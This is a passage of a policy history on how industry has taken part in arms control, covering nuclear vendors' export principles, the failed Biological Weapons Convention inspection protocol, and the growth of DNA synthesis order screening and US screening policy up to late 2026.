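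State ownership weakens the code further, because a duty to report to the government and follow its instructions adds little when the government already controls the company. If a government wants a reactor sale for diplomatic reasons, the fifth principle gives its company no independent ground for refusing. A state-owned vendor's signature could still show that its government accepts the same standards as its competitors' governments. But China's main nuclear company was outside the code, so a customer that the signatories turned down would have had another large vendor to approach.

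Neither Carnegie nor the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum cites a case in which a vendor refused a sale or changed a design because of the Principles, though vendors may have done both without announcing it. The Principles apply to about a dozen companies that sell large plants under close government supervision, whereas Khan bought from workshops and component makers.

The Principles appear to be dormant in 2026. The vendors revised them six times between December 2011 and October 2014, but Carnegie suspended the project in 2016. Three Japanese vendors repeated their commitment in the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum's *Nuclear Power Plant and Reactor Exporters' Principles of Conduct (NuPoC)* (2020). The text that accompanied their statement was still the version that took effect in January 2015.

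## The failed inspection protocol for biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no inspectors. In the 1990s its members tried to add inspections through a protocol, a supplementary treaty that would bind only the states that ratified it. The American drug industry, unlike the chemical industry a few years earlier, opposed most of the visits the draft would have allowed. The United States ended the attempt on 25 July 2001 by announcing that it would not support the draft even with changes.

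Governments had good reason to want inspections. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive biological weapons programme for 20 years while it was a party to the treaty. Iraq's programme came to light in 1995.

### From expert study to draft treaty

In 1991 the treaty's members set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study whether verification was technically possible. *The Expansion of the Biological Weapons Convention* (Paris, 2002) reports that the group met four times between March 1992 and September 1993 and examined 21 measures, ranging from monitoring scientific publications to inspecting plants and medically examining their workers. The experts concluded that no single measure could distinguish permitted from prohibited work, because almost all the relevant equipment and materials had legitimate uses. They thought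 a combination of measures could still strengthen the treaty.

A special conference in September 1994 accepted this and created the Ad Hoc Group, open to all members, to negotiate a legally binding text. Representatives of more than 50 countries began meeting in Geneva in January 1995. *Strengthening the BWC* (Tucker, 1998) describes the first two years as mostly theoretical. In 1997 the chairman, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, combined the working papers into a draft, which was 253 pages long by September. Negotiators put square brackets around any words they had not agreed on, and the number of brackets grew as fast as the text.

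The United States, which had the world's largest drug industry, contributed little for the first three years because its agencies disagreed. The departments of Defense, Energy and Commerce wanted limited inspections that would protect military secrets and business information. The staff of the National Security Council, which coordinates policy for the president, wanted stronger ones. Without agreed instructions, the American delegation could not circulate substantive policy papers. A confrontation with Iraq over UN weapons inspections made this silence embarrassing, and in January 1998 three cabinet members agreed on a compromise.

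On 30 March 2001, Tóth replaced the bracketed draft with a clean 210-page text containing his own proposed solutions to the remaining disputes. The protocol would have created an Organization for the Prohibition of Biological Weapons, a counterpart to the OPCW.

### Declarations, visits and investigations

Tóth's text had three main parts. The first would have required each state to declare its past weapons programmes once and to report every year on its biodefence work (research on protection against biological weapons), its high-containment laboratories, and other facilities that handled listed organisms or toxins.

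The effect on business depended on which facilities a state had to declare. *The Strengthened BTWC Protocol*, Dando's University of Bradford briefing paper on the 1998 draft, cites national surveys suggesting that most countries would have tens of declarable facilities, which implied between 1,600 and 3,200 worldwide. The draft exempted plants that used fermenters only to make products such as food, drink or cosmetics. But the rules were still unsettled, and some proposals in 1999 would have covered thousands of American sites. Donald Mahley, the chief US negotiator, told a congressional hearing in September 2000 that Iraq had made weapons in small fermenters, and that a threshold low enough to cover equipment of that size would also cover a great deal of ordinary industry.

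The second part consisted of non-challenge visits, which implied no accusation. The new organisation could make 120 of them a year, of three kinds:

- **Transparency visits** would go to declared facilities chosen at random, with 14 days' notice.
- **Clarification visits** would deal with a gap or ambiguity in a state's declaration.
- **Assistance visits** would help states that asked for advice on applying the protocol.

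Countries that declared more facilities would have been more likely to receive transparency visits, but no country could have received more than seven a year, and no facility more than three in five years. If states had declared as many facilities as Dando estimated, random checks would have reached only about one site in 13 to 27 each year, even if they had used all 120 visits.

The limit of seven was a compromise. Sweden had proposed dividing 50 random visits a year equally among five regional groups. Many developing countries called equal quotas discriminatory and wanted visits allocated in proportion to the number of declared facilities, which would have sent most visits to Western plants. Mahley had told Congress that the United States would not accept a purely proportional system.

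Under the third part, any member could request a challenge investigation if it suspected a violation. A facility investigation would examine a suspicious site, declared or not. A field investigation would look into a suspected release of biological agents, for example after an unusual outbreak of disease.

Supporters expected the three parts to reinforce one another. Douglas MacEachin, a former deputy director of the CIA, argued that a government planning to cheat would like to use a commercial plant as cover, since the plant could buy equipment openly (cited in Rosenberg 2001, *Allergic Reaction*). If the government had to declare the plant and might receive visitors there, it would probably move the work to a secret site. That would cost more, and any sign of activity at an undeclared site would be grounds for suspicion.

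The United States and Japan replied that violators would mostly use secret sites, and that a competent violator could fool inspectors at a declared plant. This objection applies less to clarification visits and investigations than to random visits, since a state could use the first two to ask about undeclared sites.

### Why inspectors cannot count bacteria

Nuclear and chemical inspectors can check quantities because the materials they look for do not increase by themselves. Brown, in *U.S. Government Concerns With A Compliance Protocol*, a presentation by a Commerce Department official, uses the gut bacterium *E. coli* to show why biology is different. Most strains are harmless. One cell weighs about a picogram, a trillionth of a gram, and can divide every 15 minutes in ideal conditions. One cell therefore becomes two after 15 minutes, 16 after an hour and 2ⁿ after *n* divisions:

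| Time | Divisions | Cells | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 1 picogram |
| 5 hours | 20 | about 1 million | about 1 millionth of a gram |
| 10 hours | 40 | about 1.1 trillion | about 1.1 grams |
| 12.5 hours | 50 | about 1,100 trillion | about 1.1 kilograms |

These figures are an upper limit, because real cultures grow more slowly as they run out of food. They still show why a stock-take is of little use. Someone could take a single cell from a culture collection, a loss too small for any scale to detect, and grow a new stock from it.

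A plant can destroy what it has grown before inspectors see it. Roger Majak of the Commerce Department testified at a September 2000 hearing that modern plants can sterilise themselves completely within hours (House Committee on Government Reform, *The Biological Weapon Convention*, 2001). Even a plant caught with a dangerous substance might have a legitimate reason to hold it. A company making a vaccine against botulinum toxin has to produce the toxin in quantity before inactivating it, so for part of the process its tanks contain toxin that a weapons programme could use.

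Supply records can help inspectors detect weapons production. UN inspectors in Iraq found that the government could not account for 17 tons of imported culture medium, which is used to grow bacteria. This was strong circumstantial evidence of large-scale production. But the Security Council had imposed those inspections on a defeated country and given the inspectors far wider powers than any negotiated treaty was likely to provide.

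Inspectors would learn more from taking samples than from checking records, but sampling would put companies' trade secrets at risk. A chemical sample can reveal a recipe, whereas a sample of a living culture may contain the product itself, which a competitor could grow. Majak told the subcommittee that sampling at biological plants was "out of the question". Tóth's text did not allow sampling during non-challenge visits.

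### What the associations accepted and refused

The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA) was the main industry voice. In May 1996 its executive committee endorsed the aims of the convention and said a protocol could help reduce the threat. PhRMA then set out its conditions in a policy paper.

PhRMA accepted annual declarations, as long as they contained no confidential business information. It also accepted challenge investigations, if a large majority of states approved each one on the basis of probable cause, the standard of evidence for an American search warrant. By 2000 it would also allow voluntary educational visits. It refused random visits and compulsory clarification visits. It wanted an inspected company to have the final say over what counted as a trade secret, whereas the chemical convention leaves such decisions mainly to governments and inspectors.

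PhRMA's strongest argument was that drug companies had far more valuable proprietary information at stake than makers of bulk chemicals. One estimate put the value of the DNA sequences in the microbe that produces human insulin at more than $1 billion. Majak's experience of hosting ten inspections at American chemical plants supported the comparison. Confidential information was more widespread at a biological plant, whereas a chemical plant's secrets often lay in one catalyst or technique that staff could easily keep from inspectors, and much other information about chemical production was already public.

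Companies also worried about their reputations. The public might assume that a drug company inspected for biological weapons had done something wrong, and false alarms were more likely than in chemistry because the same equipment and organisms had so many innocent uses. Woollett (1998), writing for PhRMA in *Industry's Role, Concerns, and Interests*, insisted that any monitoring begin with a presumption of innocence. She also feared expensive new regulations. PhRMA thought that a hostile state might demand visits to American plants as harassment, perhaps in retaliation for an investigation on its own territory.

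The experience of American companies inspected under the chemical convention suggests that PhRMA overstated the problems of cost and publicity, at least for routine visits. The General Accounting Office, which audits government programmes for Congress, interviewed the first seven to be inspected. All seven were satisfied that they had protected their secrets, and none reported bad publicity. They reported costs ranging from about $6,000 to $107,000, which a large drug company could easily afford. But these were chemical companies, so their experience doesn't show whether inspections would protect secrets contained in living organisms.

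Supporters of the protocol also pointed out that the US Food and Drug Administration and regulators from importing countries already inspected drug plants routinely. But a company has to accept those inspections to sell its drugs, while a visit under the protocol would bring it no comparable benefit.

### How many votes to start or stop an investigation

The negotiators disagreed about how an executive council of member states should decide on requests for challenge investigations. Under a "red-light" rule, an investigation would go ahead unless enough members voted to stop it. Under a "green-light" rule, it would go ahead only if enough members voted for it.

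If the council had 41 members, like the OPCW's, and all of them voted, a three-quarters red-light rule would require 31 votes to stop an investigation, so 11 supporters could ensure it went ahead. The three-quarters green-light rule that PhRMA wanted would require 31 votes to approve an investigation, so 11 opponents could block it. The US position from 1998, a green-light rule with a simple majority, would require 21 votes in favour.

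Governments that worried most about cheating preferred the "red light" procedure used in the chemical convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it. Those that worried about abuse preferred the "green light" procedure, under which the council must first vote to approve an inspection. They cited the nuclear test ban treaty, whose negotiators had compromised on a 60 per cent threshold for approval. Mahley defended the American version of the green light by arguing that a wrongly accused state would have a chance to present its evidence before inspectors arrived. According to Tucker, PhRMA assumed that no legitimate commercial plant would ever give the council probable cause, so a high threshold for approval would in practice keep investigators out of its members' plants.

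A green-light rule might well have protected a violator with enough allies on the council, but the voting rule may have mattered less than either side believed. No government is known to have requested a challenge inspection under the chemical convention, even though it has a red-light rule. If governments are that reluctant to accuse one another, a treaty that offers only investigations may lead to no inspections, which is one reason the European governments wanted routine visits too.

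### The Pfizer visit and the loss of trust

American drug companies' only experience of foreign biological weapons inspectors went badly. In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to exchange visits to biological sites, mainly to settle doubts about whether Russia had ended the Soviet programme. American and British teams went to Russia and complained that their hosts kept them out of suspicious areas. In February 1994 a Russian team visited a Pfizer plant in Indiana. The State Department coordinated the visit poorly, which left the wider industry more wary of international inspections. The three governments had abandoned the arrangement by 1996.

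The visit was weak evidence about the protocol, because it took place before the negotiations began and without any of the protections in the later draft. But it gave companies reason to doubt that their own government would protect them.

The White House did little to win over the drug companies. In September 1997 PhRMA representatives met National Security Council staff and pressed for a US negotiating position that would protect the companies' secrets. The administration announced its position four months later without consulting PhRMA. The position ruled out random visits but included clarification visits that a state could not refuse. Tucker contrasted this with how officials had included chemical manufacturers in treaty talks from 1978, and warned that the drug industry's hostility could prevent the Senate from approving the protocol.

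On 9 July 1998 the American delegation in Geneva introduced a paper on clarification visits. On 24 July the heads of PhRMA, the Biotechnology Industry Organization and the Animal Health Institute, which represented makers of animal medicines, wrote to senior officials asking them to withdraw it. They called clarification visits "low-threshold challenge inspections" and offered to help draft an alternative. According to Seachrist, the Washington editor of BioWorld Today, they had received no reply six weeks later, when the delegation presented the paper to the other countries.

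Officials had told the companies that spring that clarification visits were necessary to defeat proposals for random visits. The associations noticed that the paper did not offer one in place of the other, and feared they would end up with both. Tóth's text did contain both. An industry source told Seachrist that companies would now have reason to declare as little as possible, because any detail, such as the exact number of fermenters on a site, could become grounds for a visit. That would have undermined the declarations the industry said it supported.

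### A joint paper with the scientists

The industry had better relations with some of the protocol's strongest supporters. In August 2000 members of PhRMA's committee on the convention and of a working group at the Federation of American Scientists published a joint article in the trade magazine BioPharm. Its authors included staff from Merck and Glaxo Wellcome, and Barbara Hatch Rosenberg, a leading campaigner for the protocol. Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, in *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States*, reported that both groups supported annual declarations and challenge investigations, with managed access during every visit. They still disagreed about non-challenge visits, which the scientists considered essential. The industry thought the risk to secrets and reputations outweighed the value of these visits.

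They made practical proposals for the law that Congress would pass to apply the protocol in the United States. Under these proposals, the manager of a private site, rather than a government official, would decide how much access to give. Companies would help prepare and approve any declaration about their facilities, and could comment on proposed inspectors. Everyone taking part in a visit would be bound by the kind of confidentiality agreement that companies already used with one another.

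Letting site managers control access would have gone further than the chemical convention, and a dishonest manager could have used that power to hide something. But the article kept the duty to make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' questions by other means. It showed that the industry's confidentiality concerns were partly negotiable and suggested that Congress could address many of them through American law, without weakening the treaty for every other country.

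### Trial visits

Trial inspections had helped to reassure chemical companies, and several governments tried the same approach in biology. According to Rosenberg, other countries reported 12 trial visits to the negotiators, half of them with foreign participants or observers. They concluded from all 12 that non-challenge visits would increase confidence in compliance and that hosts could protect confidential information. Most of these countries already favoured visits, so their conclusions are not surprising, but 12 trials were enough to show that such visits were at least workable.

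The United States submitted no official report of its own. The Defense Department had carried out a trial at an American vaccine plant in October 1995 and said it underlined the unique difficulty of inspecting advanced biology. Congress later required further trials, including some at private sites. In 2000 the Commerce Department nearly secured a company's plant for one, but the plant changed owners and the new ones were less willing.

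Brown describes a national trial visit at a government-owned facility. The organisers wanted to test ways of protecting sensitive information while still giving visitors a useful picture of the site. The facility had to provide access, but also had to guard confidential business information as a company would. Brown lists three lessons:

- It was almost impossible to prove that no weapons work was taking place, had taken place or would take place there.
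- The visitors picked up a limited amount of proprietary information.
- Where the hosts refused access, the visitors became more suspicious, even though the hosts offered alternatives.

The first result is weak evidence against the protocol, because no inspection can prove what a site will do in the future and OPCW visits are not meant to. The second gives some support to the companies' fears, although Brown does not say how valuable the information was. The third is the hardest to reconcile with the hope that managed access would satisfy both sides, since a company that protected its secrets might leave inspectors more worried than before. All three results come from one exercise at a government site, and the official who presented it was arguing against a protocol.

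### The government's own secrets

The American government, as well as companies, had secrets to protect. Mahley estimated in 2000 that the American biodefence programme probably accounted for more than half of the world's biodefence spending. Susan Koch of the Defense Department told the same hearing that visits might reveal gaps in American defences, or expose unrelated secret work at places such as the national laboratories. Mahley gave the example of a contractor developing sensors to detect biological agents. The government would not want foreign inspectors to discover how far that work had progressed.

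Some of this work was also legally sensitive. Between 1997 and 2000, the Battelle Memorial Institute, a private research organisation under contract to the CIA, studied Soviet-designed bomblets for spreading biological agents in a project called Clear Vision. A Defense Intelligence Agency project, Jefferson, aimed to find out whether the American anthrax vaccine worked against a strain that Russian scientists had genetically modified. Officials regarded both projects as defensive, but whether they complied with the BWC is disputed. The New York Times revealed them on 4 September 2001, six weeks after the United States rejected the protocol.

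The CBW Conventions Bulletin (2001) argued that month that other states would generally find such work reassuring if governments routinely declared its location and general nature. If the same information leaked, it could encourage other governments to try prohibited work themselves. This is a good argument for declarations, but a government that had already kept such projects secret would have found it uncomfortable to start declaring them.

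The defence and intelligence agencies therefore had their own reasons to oppose intrusive visits, independent of PhRMA's position. It is harder to show how far these projects influenced the decision. In September 2000 Koch was still telling Congress that the American negotiating position adequately protected biodefence, and Rosenberg reports that the United States had already won loopholes limiting which defence facilities states would have to declare.

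### The rejection of July 2001

President George W. Bush's administration reviewed the policy soon after taking office. The review reportedly found 38 substantive problems with Tóth's text. Disarmament Diplomacy reported that officials told Tóth in Washington on 22 May that they would work with him on a strategy for the next session once the review was complete. At that session, Mahley announced that the United States could not support the text.

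He said the protocol would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance and would put both national security and business information at risk. He argued that visits to randomly selected facilities were unlikely to find anything and would mostly fall on countries that were unlikely to be cheating. The administration also feared that the protocol would weaken export controls on dual-use equipment, which several developing countries wanted to abolish among treaty members. Rosenberg answered that the article on exports contained only guidelines, which each state could apply as it saw fit.

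In International Information Programs' *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), Mahley added that the United States had never regarded the text as a verification protocol. The United States took verification to mean detecting a violation with high confidence before it became a serious military threat, and no known method could do that for biological weapons. He had said much the same in 2000, but he still thought then that a protocol would be worth having because it would make cheating harder. The subcommittee's chairman, Christopher Shays, had summed up this position as "it won't do much, but it's better than nothing", and Mahley had nodded.

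America's European allies still took that view, as did James Leonard, a former US ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament. He told Congress that month that completing the protocol would improve American security despite its clear imperfections (Mahley 2001, *The Biological Weapons Convention*, testimony released by the State Department). But the Ad Hoc Group worked by consensus, so American opposition was enough to stop the protocol. That December the United States also proposed ending the group's mandate, and later talks took a different form.

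### Who was responsible?

Reporters asked Mahley whether drug industry lobbying had led to the decision. He said it had not. He said all the agencies concerned had judged whether the text would meet American security aims at an acceptable cost, and the cost to drug companies was only one component. He added that he had raised many of the same objections under the previous administration.

Much of the record supports Mahley's denial that companies dictated policy, though he had an obvious interest in making it. The Defense and Energy departments had wanted limited inspections for reasons of their own. In 1998 the administration went ahead with clarification visits over the written objections of three trade associations. By the summer of 2001, according to Rosenberg, the associations were avoiding any public position on Tóth's text. PhRMA had also declined to testify at the 2000 hearing, which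 is hard to reconcile with the idea that the industry led a public campaign to kill the treaty.

The companies helped weaken the draft. American negotiators adopted several of their demands, including the ban on sampling during visits and the host's control over access. Rosenberg also blames the United States for changing the purpose of random visits from "confirming the accuracy of declarations" to "increasing confidence in the consistency of declarations". The extracts in Brown's presentation contain almost the same weaker wording. Each change made visits less likely to reveal a violation, which strengthened the case that the protocol was not worth its risks. It was somewhat disingenuous of the administration to reject the text as too weak after its own delegation had asked for much of what made it weak.

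Rosenberg goes further and accuses officials of encouraging industry criticism and using it to hide their own concerns. The secret biodefence projects make this plausible, but she wrote before they became public and cites no document showing that officials used the companies in this way. She believes the real motive was the new administration's hostility to arms control treaties in general, but that cannot explain the deadlock under President Clinton, when the same agencies were already resisting intrusive visits.

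Most of the responsibility for the protocol's failure lies with the government. Companies can be expected to resist inspections that cost them money and offer little in return, and officials have to decide whether the public benefit is worth that cost. Officials could have reduced the cost by consulting the industry earlier, holding trial visits at private plants and promising the legal protections in the joint paper.

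European drug and biotechnology companies, many of them part of the same multinationals as the American ones, worked with their governments on policies that supported the protocol. This suggests that the industry's commercial interests did not make opposition inevitable. Even with American acceptance, the protocol might still have failed, because China, Cuba, Iran, Libya and Pakistan also had significant objections to the text.

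## Biotechnology companies since 2001: treaty talks and DNA order screening

After the United States rejected the inspection protocol in July 2001, biotechnology companies no longer had treaty inspections to prepare for or a draft to lobby against. Since then, they have contributed to preventing biological weapons mainly through their ordinary business. Companies that make DNA to order screen their customers' orders using a standard they wrote themselves. Leading American suppliers now want Congress to make this screening compulsory.

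### Inspection plans from industry scientists

Some people in the industry thought inspections might work. In 2004 the think tank CSIS brought together 14 experts, most of them veterans of drug and biotechnology companies, to plan trial inspections at American plants. They included Will Carpenter, who had chaired the chemical industry's working group on its own treaty, and two former Iraq weapons inspectors. CSIS's *Resuscitating the Bioweapons Ban* (2004) presents their plans. The experts doubted the common claim that nobody could verify the BWC, because the government had never properly tested that claim. A 1999 law required a thorough assessment of on-site inspections, but the executive branch had not carried one out.

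Companies would volunteer to host the trials. The inspectors would first study public information about the site and adjust their tactics and the make-up of the team. They would then spend about five days at the plant. They would tour it, examine its collection of microbe strains and take a sample of a final product, then read records, interview staff and check the answers against each other.

The experts expected inspectors to look for departures from normal scientific and industrial practice, rather than try to find a weapon by counting bacteria. Inspectors would ask whether the plant's work made sense operationally, scientifically and financially. For example, a company that bought far more growth medium than its sales could explain would have to account for the difference.

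Companies could black out confidential data unrelated to the treaty. But the experts accepted sampling, which an American official had called "out of the question" four years earlier. They considered it the best way, apart from reading documents, to find clear evidence of a violation. In a routine inspection of a manufacturing plant, inspectors would automatically sample only a final product. The trials would test whether companies could accept more sampling than that.

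The plans show that people who knew the industry well thought inspections could work, but not that the industry would have accepted them. Several of the experts had retired or moved to universities, and CSIS lists none of them as representing PhRMA, the drug companies' association. The trials also depended on what the report called an "about-face" in American policy. There seems to be no account of a completed trial, and governments did not put verification back on the treaty's agenda until 2022.

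### The working group in Geneva

The 2022 review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, with compliance and verification among its seven topics. The group decides by consensus, so a single government can block its report.

The group's draft report would create one body to review developments in science and technology, another to organise international cooperation and assistance, and a further working group, open to all members, to work on verification. Even if governments adopt the whole draft, biotechnology companies will face more talks about verification rather than inspections. At the August 2026 session, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), the United States questioned the words "legally-binding", and India wanted any verification arrangements to apply equally to every member. On the last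 day, a Dutch facilitator proposed compromise wording on what the verification discussions might cover, and delegations accepted almost all of it.

By the end of August, delegations had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the text, but they can withdraw their agreement to any part if they fail to agree on the whole. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and disputes remained over trade restrictions and the role of consensus in the new bodies. The United States also wanted to delete a reference to the voluntary Tianjin guidelines on codes of conduct for scientists, which China supports.

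The group's tenth and last session opened on 7 December 2026, with five days left to agree on the report. *AI boosting biological weapons threat*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged governments to reach consensus that week so that the next review conference could adopt the report in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, had warned in August that failure would take the process back to "square one".

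Companies have little visible role in these talks. Governments did the negotiating at the August session, and trade associations do not appear in CBW Events' account of it. Under the draft, governments would nominate experts to the science body. The experts would act as individuals and declare conflicts of interest. A company scientist could presumably serve, but would not represent the industry in the way the ICCA represents chemical manufacturers at the OPCW.

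### How a supplier checks an order

Biologists often order DNA online. They send a company the sequence they want, written as a string of letters, and the company builds the molecule and ships it. Researchers use this synthetic DNA for many purposes, including developing vaccines. Its potential for misuse became widely known in 2002, when scientists at the State University of New York reported making live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, without using any natural virus.

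A DNA order is a good point for a check because it is where a digital sequence becomes physical material. *Gene Synthesis Security* (2024), a paper by NSCEB, a US congressional commission on biotechnology, outlines a process in which the supplier or an outside firm screens both the sequence and the researcher. The supplier then fills or refuses the order, and may alert the authorities if it refuses.

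Suppose a university laboratory working on a vaccine orders a gene found in a dangerous virus. The supplier's software compares the sequence with a database of regulated pathogens and toxins and finds a match. The order may still be legitimate, since vaccine research often requires such genes and harmless organisms can have similar ones. An expert reviews the match, and the supplier confirms that the laboratory exists and that the customer works there, and asks what the gene is for. If the answers are satisfactory, the supplier ships the order and keeps a record. An order for an ordinary gene usually needs only a basic check on the customer.

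### A standard written by companies

The first companies to screen DNA orders were not legally required to do so. One of them was Blue Heron Biotech, an American supplier founded in 1999. After the anthrax letters of 2001, it agreed to test new software that compared orders with the genomes of regulated pathogens. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces what followed.

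Suppliers soon had legal and commercial reasons to act together. In 2004 Congress made it a serious crime to make the smallpox virus without permission, but defined the virus so broadly that the ban arguably covered a harmless relative used as a vaccine. Suppliers worried that filling an innocent order could implicate them in a felony. In 2006 a reporter for The Guardian, using an invented company name, had a short fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London. The fragment was chosen to be as harmless as possible, but the story showed that many suppliers did not always screen orders.

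Blue Heron and six other companies formed a consortium that summer. They wanted to reduce the risk of misuse and to lobby for sensible regulation to be in place before anything went wrong. They worked with the FBI on a procedure for reporting suspicious orders. The consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

By 2009 companies were promoting two rival screening standards. A group founded by German suppliers had drafted a code that required experts to review suspicious matches. Two of the largest suppliers, GeneArt of Germany and DNA2.0 of the United States, proposed a fully automatic check against a preselected, continually updated list of dangerous sequences. This check would have been faster and cheaper but less thorough. Critics objected that many firms already screened more carefully, and the two companies withdrew the proposal within about two months.

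GeneArt and DNA2.0 then joined Blue Heron, GenScript and IDT in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), announced on 19 November 2009. Its protocol was close to the German group's code and kept the expert review. Members agreed to:

- screen every gene sequence against databases of pathogens and toxins;
- check every customer, and independently verify those who ordered regulated sequences;
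- keep records for eight years;
- refuse and report suspicious orders;
- comply with the relevant laws.

Competition could have led companies to adopt the cheaper standard, but criticism from within the field helped prevent this. The industry was small at the time, and a few large suppliers could agree on a standard among themselves.

The US government published its own draft guidance eight days after the consortium's announcement and a final version in October 2010. The guidance was voluntary. Many suppliers were relieved to have it, though some thought it set a lower standard than the one they already followed. The consortium revised its protocol in 2017, partly to match the guidance, and promised to supply DNA from regulated pathogens only to genuine laboratories doing legitimate research.

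### Who screens and who pays

The consortium's share of the market is hard to establish. The group had 23 members in 2022, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), but that number does not show how much DNA they sell. A 2015 study by the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research centre, found that voluntary compliance with the government's guidance was widespread. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that by 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened orders, while smaller ones did so inconsistently.

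*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026), a post by the biosecurity group Sentinel Bio, sets a goal that more than 80 per cent of suppliers screen both orders and customers by 2030. It also sets a goal that 90 per cent of suppliers correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Membership of the consortium does not guarantee that a supplier can do this. Suppliers must show that they can screen when they join, but EBRC notes that the consortium does not require them to prove it again.

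Screening also puts companies at a disadvantage against competitors that do not screen. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* explains that this disadvantage is growing because DNA has become much cheaper to make while skilled labour has become more expensive. For example, if an expert's review of a flagged order costs $100, that is a tenth of the price of a $1,000 gene but half the price of a $200 one. Screening may also annoy customers, who do not like to wait or explain confidential research.

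The main commercial reason leading suppliers support a binding rule is probably that it would impose the same costs on their competitors. The companies in the 2006 consortium, however, were asking for well-designed regulation before prices had fallen so far. Twist Bioscience and Ginkgo Bioworks, two American biotechnology companies, have endorsed screening bills in Congress. Mehta and Hopkins consider such support relatively rare for an industry, but add that the details of any law matter to the companies.

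### The call for a law in June 2026

On 3 June 2026, biotechnology and AI leaders published an open letter asking American legislators to make screening mandatory. Two Washington policy groups, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), organised it, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) contains the text and list of signatories.

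The signatories want suppliers of synthetic DNA, and manufacturers of the machines that make it, to screen requests for dangerous sequences and verify customers. They also want suppliers to keep records of orders and sequences so that investigators can trace a threat that screening missed. They asked Congress to act "this session" and suggested that states consider setting their own requirements, based on existing federal and industry guidelines.

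They write that AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about difficult laboratory procedures, and that AI may help people overcome the lack of knowledge that has kept most of them from making biological weapons. But they call the evidence on the present threat "genuinely mixed" and say the case for screening DNA orders does not depend on any particular view of AI.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI all signed. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, and Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist known for his scepticism about AI, also signed. These names drew attention to the proposal, but AI companies would bear almost none of its cost. Screening by DNA suppliers would provide another barrier if the AI companies' own safeguards failed.

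The signatures from the DNA industry are stronger evidence of commitment because the signatories' companies would have to meet the requirements and submit to enforcement, though they would also benefit if competitors had to do the same. These signatories include the chief executives of Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, as well as James Diggans, a Twist vice president who chairs the IGSC's board.

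Senators took up the letter within weeks. That June, Senator Ossoff's office (2026) cited it in its own letter to the White House science office, warning that some suppliers may not screen customers thoroughly or keep records of past orders.

### The American policy of November 2026

In April 2024, President Biden's administration issued a framework that would require researchers with federal grants to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened orders, starting on 26 April 2025. A stricter second stage was due in October 2026, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days.

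The replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. It phases in over 340 days and takes full effect in October 2027. It still works through federal funding, but has much stronger enforcement than the 2024 framework, which relied largely on suppliers to vouch for their own compliance. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the main terms.

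Anyone receiving federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen orders of 50 or more nucleotides (the units that make up DNA and RNA) with a system verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards. The supplier must also verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years, the same period the consortium chose in 2009. New benchtop machines must run only jobs that a verified system has authorised.

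NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test both the screening systems and the suppliers. The testing addresses the consortium's failure to retest its members. Screening system operators will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report any concerns they cannot resolve.

The penalties fall on the buyers, who can lose their funding immediately and become ineligible for more for up to five years if they violate the rules. Compliance is also a condition of payment under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. A single researcher's violation can count against a whole university, so universities have a strong reason to control what their laboratories buy.

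The policy's main gap is that it does not cover companies, laboratories and individuals without federal money, and nothing requires certified suppliers to apply the same checks to them. It encourages wider use of screening but has no means of enforcing it. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, points to another gap in the rules on benchtop machines, which apply only to new machines and let manufacturers choose whether to buy back those already in use.

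Most estimates of the policy's coverage are about three-quarters, but they measure different things. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* estimates that the policy covers about three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA, while *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that a quarter of human pathogen research in the United States has no federal funding. Neither figure measures how much of the risk the policy covers. A university with federal grants already has safety officers and much to lose, so the remaining quarter may well account for more than a quarter of the risk.

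### Bills in Congress and rules abroad

Only Congress can make screening mandatory across the American market. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741). It would require every supplier that sells to American customers to screen orders, with audits and tests designed to expose weaknesses, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. A House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, as Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) records.

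Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027. NTI wants their sponsors to combine them and the next Congress to pass the combined bill early in its term. The Commerce Department would then have a year to issue binding rules. California and New York have bills of their own, but suppliers could struggle to follow different rules in each state. A signatory of the June letter argues in *It's not safe to leave biosecurity to the honor system*, published in The Scientist, that state rules would also be easy to get around.

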